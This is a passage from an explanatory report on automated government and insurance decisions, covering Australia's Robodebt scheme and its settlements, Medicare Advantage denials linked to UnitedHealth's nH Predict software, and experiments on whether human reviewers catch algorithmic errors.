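The rulings did not reliably reach the department's reviewers either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted at a hearing in January 2023 that she had never read a key tribunal ruling from 2017 (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). A person who asked for an internal review therefore relied on a branch whose manager did not know the strongest argument for cancelling the debt.

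Other warnings had no more effect. According to Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*, the agency commissioned a review in 2017 but discontinued it after it found "a lot of flaws". In 2018 a private law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the scheme might be unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid records that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had recommended improvements in April 2017. But the Royal Commission later found that deception involving the department had influenced the Ombudsman's report.

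The commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had used information about recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism. Tudge rejected that finding.

### The Amato case and the refunds

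Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the government faced a public ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. On 27 November it agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid because the information available could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money.

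This ruling was also about one person's debt, but it was public, it came from a court, and its reasoning applied to every debt of the same kind. Eight days earlier, the law firm Gordon Legal had begun a class action on behalf of everyone affected, so the government could no longer settle the matter by dropping a single debt.

Changing the rule for new debts did not cancel the old ones. In February 2020 the government accepted in its court defence that averaging provided no legal basis for a debt, but denied that it had to return the money, arguing that some people had really been overpaid. On 29 May it promised to refund all repayments on averaged debts, along with interest charges and recovery fees. Refunds began in late July, more than three years after Carney's first ruling, and the government reduced unpaid averaged debts to zero.

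Centrelink could not replace the averaged debts with other figures, as Ofqual had replaced its calculated grades with teachers' grades, because it had never gathered evidence of what most of these people earned each fortnight. It therefore cancelled the averaged debts altogether, including any that a proper investigation would have confirmed. Because it had skipped that investigation, the government could not recover many genuine overpayments without starting again.

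### Two settlements

The class action was named after Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. In November 2020, on the first day of the trial, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds, without admitting liability. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. Each person's share was simple interest on the money taken from them for the time the government had kept it. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the settlement left roughly 394,000 people with an average of about A$260 each.

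About 202,000 other members of the class received nothing. The department had largely calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements, which they had often sent in response to a Robodebt letter. Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

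The government set up a Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, and it reported on 7 July 2023. Its hearings brought out thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2024, two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

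| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts claimed unlawfully | A$1,763 million | about 433,000 |
| Part of those debts collected, for refund | A$751 million | about 381,000 |
| First settlement | A$112 million, including legal costs | about 394,000 |
| Second settlement | A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for costs | about 125,000 registered |

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion of it is money the government never collected and had no right to claim. Even without that amount, the scheme lost a great deal of money, although it was meant to save it. The Greens cite a Royal Commission estimate that it had cost A$565 million overall before the second settlement.

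Under the new settlement, people who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who had an averaged debt but never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. The payments could have reduced people's benefits, but parliament exempted them from the income tests in September 2026, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

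The settlement also put some of the burden back on recipients. Unlike the first settlement, it required them to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave the deadline as 6 March 2026, but the court later admitted people who registered by 15 May. One objector warned that poor and vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they had to act. Another pointed out that people who could not afford a doctor at the time would now struggle to prove that the debt had made them ill. Beach did not think these objections justified rejecting the settlement, and the fixed payments do help people without evidence. Still, far fewer people registered than had received an unlawful debt, and any compensation left over returns to the government.

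### What money could not undo

Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. Members of the class told Murphy of suicidal thoughts, serious anxiety, and shame at being branded welfare cheats. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" and referred to many documented deaths connected with a debt. The second settlement lets people close to someone who died claim for psychiatric illness caused by the death.

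Jenny Miller, whose son died, objected to the first settlement because nobody in power had been held responsible for the scheme. "There has been no accountability," she told the court (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021). In 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, according to the Mansfield Courier.

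Refunds could not undo the months people spent believing they owed the government money, so the date the government stopped averaging mattered more than how generous the eventual settlement was. If it had suspended averaging in mid-2017, after the first 29 rulings, it would have spared people another two and a half years of demands.

### A rule that was easy to explain

If the letter had read "we assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", Mia could have seen the mistake at once and replied that she had lost her job halfway through the year. But the lawyers in 2014 and the tribunal members understood the formula, and the demands still continued. An explanation gives people grounds to object, but somebody with power over the system has to act on the objection.

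Robodebt needed a legal review that could block the scheme until parliament changed the law, and a check on outcomes. Before sending any demands, the department could have picked 500 debts calculated by averaging income at random, obtained the pay records from employers, and counted how many people owed the money. Tribunal cases could not supply that figure, because people who appeal are not a random sample. The check might have shown that averaging was useful for choosing cases to investigate, even though averaging could not prove a debt.

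The government also had no effective duty to respond when it kept losing for the same reason. One solution would be to set a deadline for an agency to either appeal or suspend a rule once a tribunal rejects the basis of a whole class of decisions. An agency might object that a single mistaken tribunal member could then halt a national programme. The right to appeal answers much of that objection, since a higher body could correct the mistake, and an agency with a sound rule should want that body to rule on it. Murphy similarly wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by either heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

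### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, which the government counts as 56. Several address these gaps directly:

- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear path to review, plain-language information about how each system works, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts.
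- It should consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.
- New policy proposals should state whether they need legislation, and should include any legal advice on that question when they go to Cabinet ministers.
- Departments should bring significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and the tribunal should publish important first-level decisions on social security.

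The recommendation on legal advice is the strongest, because it would have shown Cabinet the 2014 warning. The recommendation on tribunal rulings is weaker, because senior officials would learn of a ruling but would not have to appeal it or change the rule. By 2018 the responsible departments had received legal warnings from their own lawyers, the tribunal and an outside firm, so more information might not have been enough.

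The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body for automated decisions, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and have some promise against systemic harm, but that they have not been tested against such harm and do little about its deeper causes.

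By late 2026 Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the federal government announced in July that it would regulate them, with the Attorney-General in charge. On 7 September an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main provisions: risk assessments before automation, explanations for the people affected, a power for humans to override high-risk systems, a public register, and audits by the Ombudsman. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but this would add little in a case like Robodebt, which was already unlawful. The audits would add more, because the Ombudsman could examine a system without waiting for individuals to appeal.

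Meanwhile, the government was preparing to restart another automated welfare system. The targeted compliance framework penalises people on benefits who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. The government began suspending its harshest penalties more than two years ago because of software errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that these penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The employment department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. This time the government at least suspended the penalties while it worked on the system, but it planned to resume them before parliament had passed a law providing for the audits that the Royal Commission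 proposed.

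## Appeals against care denials in Medicare Advantage

Australian tribunals cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time while the government kept issuing new ones. Appeals have a similar weakness in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal, but patients appeal only about one in nine. Most of the rest are never reviewed, and a lawsuit over software called nH Predict has drawn attention to them.

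### How insurers decide on care

Medicare pays private insurers to cover people who choose them over traditional Medicare, the government's own plan. More than half of beneficiaries now belong to a private plan. The insurer receives a largely fixed sum for each member, so it makes more money if it spends less on care.

Insurers require prior authorization for many expensive services, meaning that the patient's doctor must get the insurer to agree beforehand that the care is medically necessary. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports about 1.7 of these decisions per member. Traditional Medicare made only about 628,000 in total, because it requires authorization for few services. Such checks can prevent waste. When traditional Medicare began requiring authorization for repeated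 non-emergency ambulance trips, it saved about $650 million over four years.

Software can also speed up the process. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid access to care as a potential benefit, but also cites reports of inappropriate denials.

The dispute over nH Predict concerns skilled nursing facilities, where patients get short-term nursing and therapy after leaving the hospital. The insurer decides whether to pay for admission and later when to stop paying. It issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage to end payment during a stay.

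The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. UnitedHealth says it began using the software in July 2019. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

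Suppose Ruth, 84, breaks her hip, and the software estimates she will need 17 days in a nursing facility. Some patients like her go home after 12 days, while others need 30 because they catch an infection or live alone up a flight of stairs. The estimate can help staff plan her discharge, but it cannot show whether she can walk to the bathroom on day 17. If her insurer stopped paying that day because of the estimate, it would make much the same mistake as Robodebt, which treated an average as a fact about each fortnight.

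### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, seeking to represent everyone in the same position.

They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in place of doctors' judgement, and that it knew patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter writes that, according to internal naviHealth documents obtained by the news site STAT, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the target may have done more harm than any flaw in the software, because it gave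 staff a reason to follow the estimate even when a patient was clearly not ready to leave.

UnitedHealth replies that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the plaintiffs can win by showing that the software decided instead. They do not have to show how the software reached its estimates or that the estimates were inaccurate.

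The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict software works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's files, along with records of the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth and of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. The court did not order it to disclose the software's data, rules or source code, which the judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims.

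In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first round of evidence to the named plaintiffs, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Evidence about all members could show a pattern that would not be visible in any single file.

By September 2026 the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth let the software decide or whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class status and set December 2027 as the earliest time for a trial. Those dates may slip, because in its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others.

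At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defence could matter a great deal because one measure of the loss in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) is the extra premium that members paid for clinician reviews they did not get.

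### Denial rates for care after hospital

In October 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that between 2019 and 2022 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) at much higher rates than requests for other services. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the blog post *What an 80% Reversal Rate Reveals About AI-Powered Health Insurance Denials* (2026).

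The increase followed UnitedHealth's adoption of nH Predict, but that does not prove the software caused it. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, and according to a sworn statement in the Lokken case, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

The federal health department's inspector general has since published more detailed figures for requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. In the table, the results for nursing facilities come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, and those for other facilities come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

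| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, whole of 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

NaviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to nursing facilities. It denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Patients who appealed naviHealth's denials won 97% of the time. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures concern admission, whereas Lokken's insurer cut off his payments during a stay. The inspector general also does not mention nH Predict, so the figures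 are evidence about naviHealth's decisions in general but not about that software.

The newest national data are the 2025 results that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, required insurers to publish by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests on average, with UnitedHealth highest at 17%, and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The fall in the reversal rate from 81% in 2024 does not show that first decisions have improved, because the 2024 figures cover all insurers and KFF calculated the averages differently.

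### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Nationally, patients appealed about 12 of every 100 denials in 2024. Insurers overturned about 80% of those, or roughly 10, and upheld the other two. The remaining 88 were never tested on appeal. Of the year's 4.1 million denials, insurers overturned about 380,000, and about 3.6 million went untested.

If we count every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right, then

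share of all denials that were wrong = 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × *u*

where *u* is the share of untested denials that were wrong. If *u* is 0, about 10% of all denials were wrong, and if *u* is 1, about 98% were. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow this range, because patients and their doctors choose which denials to appeal. Two insurers with 1,000 denials each could have identical appeal statistics and very different error rates:

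| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 96 (48%) | 96 (12%) |
| Correct denials | 800 | 200 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 24 (3%) | 24 (12%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 96 of 120 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |

Insurer A's patients are good at recognising a wrong denial, while insurer B's patients appeal roughly at random. The "90% error rate" that news reports often attribute to nH Predict has a more extreme version of the same problem. If only 0.2% of patients appealed, a 90% success rate on appeal is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

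A successful appeal does not always mean the original denial was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid outside review. If it upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and if the reviewer overturns the denial, that lowers the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. Insurers in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, face no automatic outside review, and they reversed only 47% of appealed denials in 2025.

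A very high overturn rate is still a warning sign. Few people appeal in traditional Medicare either, but only 29% of their appeals succeeded in 2022, so selective appeals do not always produce a rate of 80% or more. This comparison is limited because the services differ. When UnitedHealth reverses 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that patients appeal, either its first decisions are unreliable or it is unwilling to defend them. In both cases, the insurer saves money mainly on patients who don't appeal.

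### Reviewing a random sample

A regulator could estimate the missing quantity, *u*, by drawing 400 unappealed denials at random and having independent clinicians review each patient's full records under Medicare's coverage rules. If the clinicians found that 120 of the denials, or 30%, were wrong, the true share among all unappealed denials would probably be within about 4.5 percentage points of 30%. Setting *u* to 0.30 in the formula gives an overall error rate of about 36%.

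Because the regulator picks cases at random, a confused patient with no family is as likely to be selected as one whose daughter is a lawyer. The reviewers should not know which cases the insurer denied, so the regulator would need to mix in some approvals. Reviewing those would also show how often the insurer pays for unnecessary care. Two clinicians may disagree about the same patient, so a second one should read at least some of the files.

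The inspector general's office did something close to this for an April 2022 report. It examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of their appeals. If the sample followed the same pattern, about 6 of every 100 denials were wrong and later overturned, and about 7 were wrong among the 92 or so that nobody appealed. Patients would then have appealed many of the wrong denials, and the overturn rate greatly overstated the overall error rate.

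That result is no reassurance about nH Predict, because the sample covered all kinds of care and dates from a few weeks before UnitedHealth started using the software. Even a 13% error rate would mean more than half a million wrong denials at the 2024 volume.

### Who appeals, and how long it takes

In 2024, members appealed between 1.6% of denials (at Kaiser) and 19.9% (at CVS Health). The inspector general's figures show more appeals for long-term care hospitals than for nursing facilities, perhaps because a hospital stay costs more or because hospital staff help. CMS collects only totals for each insurance contract, so the data do not show whether people with dementia, little money or no relatives appeal less often. They probably do, because a patient who needs a nursing facility has just left hospital, and the appeal involves deadlines, medical records and unfamiliar terms.

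Federal rules set a time limit for each stage before a hearing.

| Stage | Ordinary limit | Urgent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's decision on a request | 14 days in 2025, 7 days from 2026 | 72 hours |
| Appeal to the insurer | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Automatic independent review, if the insurer upholds its denial | 30 days | 72 hours |

A patient who loses at all these stages can appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually to a federal court, but this may take months or years. Insurers usually decide well within the time limits, and in 2025 the median time for a first decision was about one day. But an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many patients spend that time in the hospital, and their plan may charge them for each day.

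Patients whose insurer wants to stop paying during a stay can use a faster procedure. If Ruth's payments are due to end on day 17, she must receive notice at least two days before. She has until noon on day 16 to appeal to an independent organisation, which normally decides by the day after it gets her records. If she loses, she can ask for a reconsideration, which may take another 14 days. If the facility charges $500 a day, Ruth would have to risk $7,000 to stay while she waits.

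If she stays and wins, the insurer pays the bill. If she cannot take the risk and goes home, winning later does very little for her, because there is no bill to refund and she may already have fallen or lost strength that therapy in those weeks would have restored. Reversal therefore works best for families with savings. Some patients also die before the dispute ends. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, lists Carol Clemens and William Hull among the plaintiffs in the Lokken case. In August, the company's *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026) listed their estates instead.

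### Continued coverage and automatic review

Medicare could reduce this harm by making insurers pay for care until the independent organisation decides. It already protects hospital patients this way. Those who contest their discharge on time do not pay for the extra days while they wait for the decision. Some people would appeal just to gain a few days in a nursing facility, but the decision comes quickly enough to keep that cost low. Paying during the appeal would also give insurers a reason to send the records promptly.

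An independent reviewer automatically checks a denial only if the patient has appealed and the insurer has upheld it. Reviewing every denial would add millions of cases a year. CMS could instead start by sending the reviewer a random sample of nursing facility denials, which are almost always overturned on appeal, while the patients still need the care. These reviews would correct individual mistakes and measure how common they are.

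### Published data and the WISeR pilot

Insurers now have to publish denial rates, but only for all services together, so a member who needs a nursing facility cannot find out how often a plan refuses one. KFF says insurers can publish percentages without counts, so a plan that reports no successful appeals may have received no appeals. CMS is testing data collection by type of service in 2026 and expects to require it from all plans in 2027, though KFF thinks the data will take several years to appear.

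The inspector general wants CMS to go further and regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. It also recommended that CMS fix the faults in first reviews that lead to so many reversals. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with that recommendation. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that the government must demand more information from insurers. Better data would help a regulator choose which insurers to examine, but the regulator would still need a random sample to estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong.

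Congress was considering the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act in August 2026. LeadingAge, an association of care providers that supports the bill, says it would streamline prior authorization and increase oversight of how plans use it. Insurers have voluntarily promised to require prior authorization less often, and Healthcare Dive reports that by April 2026 they claimed to have cut its use by 11%. These cuts spare some patients a review but don't improve the remaining reviews.

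CMS is also bringing software-assisted authorization into traditional Medicare through its WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies review the requests using AI and other tools, and a licensed clinician must confirm each denial. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them an incentive to deny care. Savings alone will not show that the pilot works, because wrong denials also save money. Evaluators would need to check whether a random sample of denials was correct.

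### State laws and review by a clinician

Several states have passed laws on AI in coverage decisions. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from relying solely on data about groups of patients. According to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Colorado's HB 26-1139 sets requirements for health insurers that use AI in utilization review, the process of deciding whether care is necessary. It also prohibits insurers and public programmes from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system conducts.

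These laws are unlikely to help Ruth, who has to rely on federal rules for protection. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and it also barred several of the claims in the Lokken case.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to apply coverage criteria no stricter than those of traditional Medicare, and a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, CMS added that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not stop paying based on the prediction alone, and must first reassess the patient's condition.

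The inspector general's figures date from June 2024, when these rules had been in force for five months, and insurers still reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed. No comparable figure exists from before the rules, so they may have helped somewhat, but requiring a clinician's approval evidently did not make first decisions reliable. The review may be very brief. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors rejected claims in batches at about one a second. A clinician may also have an incomplete file, or may simply follow the software's estimate, a tendency researchers have tested in experiments.

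CMS could make the review easier to check by requiring the clinician to record what has changed in the patient's condition. If the clinician writes that Ruth can now climb stairs unaided, her therapist can confirm or dispute it the same day. If the clinician writes only that she has reached her projected discharge date, the insurer has broken the rule, and an independent reviewer can see that without knowing how nH Predict calculated 17 days.

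## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Medicare's rule that a clinician must review a denial is one of many that rely on a person to catch software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies from around the world, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of American risk-scoring tools. Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe to use.

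### What the policies ask of reviewers

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee approve each output without reading the file. Another 14 stress that a person keeps the discretion to override the software. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Under those seven taken together, reviewers should be free to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh its output against the other relevant factors in the case.

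Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes it difficult for reviewers to catch a model's errors. A reviewer may miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or may act on a false alarm. Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen software make a mistake stop using it even though it predicts better than they do. Green adds that organisations usually install software because it outperforms their staff in some respect, and then ask the same staff to check it.

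Green's second finding is that assuming human review works can lead institutions to accept a tool without resolving their doubts about it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it may change one, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's own doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness.

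Human review also gives an organisation someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Risk scores before trial

In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published two studies of how people use risk scores, with online crowd workers as participants. The participants estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely a defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial (Lai and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*).

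According to Green's later summary, an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but participants were poor at judging when to depart from it. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that participants who had the tool were more likely to predict a high risk for black defendants, so people who are supposed to correct an algorithm's bias could add their own.

Crowd workers have no legal training, and their answers did not affect real defendants, but judges have shown a similar problem. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Whether judges detained too many people depends partly on how much weight one gives to public safety. The racial difference at equal scores is harder to defend, unless the cases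 differed in ways the score missed.

### Transparent models and two odd apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether the readable models that Rudin recommends make a reviewer's job easier. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw the same model predictions for the same apartments, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group worked without a model.

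Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model less than people who could not.

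The researchers suspected that the formula distracted participants from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and among them the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't essentially disappeared. One weakness of the first experiment is that participants received a flat $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for being careful.

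Experts make similar mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In another study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and wrong suggestions from an AI system made even experienced readers much less accurate.

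A readable model is still valuable to the people who design or audit a system, because they have time to study it. A reviewer with a queue of cases may benefit more from a note on what is unusual about the current case.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Reviewers might do better if they were told what was wrong with the software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave professionals such a warning in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

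The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with other details, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

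Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models. The researchers warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants had said beforehand that they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and participants overrode the fair model to suit such preferences.

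Automation bias explains only part of this. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team, wrote that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. People who ignore software may replace its bias with their own. Money may also have mattered. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the discriminatory models were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%. Employees face a similar pressure at work, and participants in follow-up interviews and workshops said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

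In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) looked for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though the experiment could not show how long the effect would last.

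There is less evidence on language models, and it is newer. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), reports that biased hiring recommendations from a language model changed people's decisions. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on AI assistance that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. If the effect is real, a test of reviewers in their first week would overstate how well they perform after a year.

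### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to receive a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is 18 or more, the system labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

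For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some families got the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

| Families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of those investigated who then received services |
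|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| All others | about 30% | 15% |

The screeners investigated families with understated scores about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. The last column suggests they were right to, because investigators who visited those families were much more likely to decide that the families needed help.

The screeners did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 57% of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all families given that label. The county investigated about 45% of reports overall.

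De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the screeners' discretion reduced them. The findings are compatible because the first study compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while the second compared the screeners' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone.

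### Why the screeners did better

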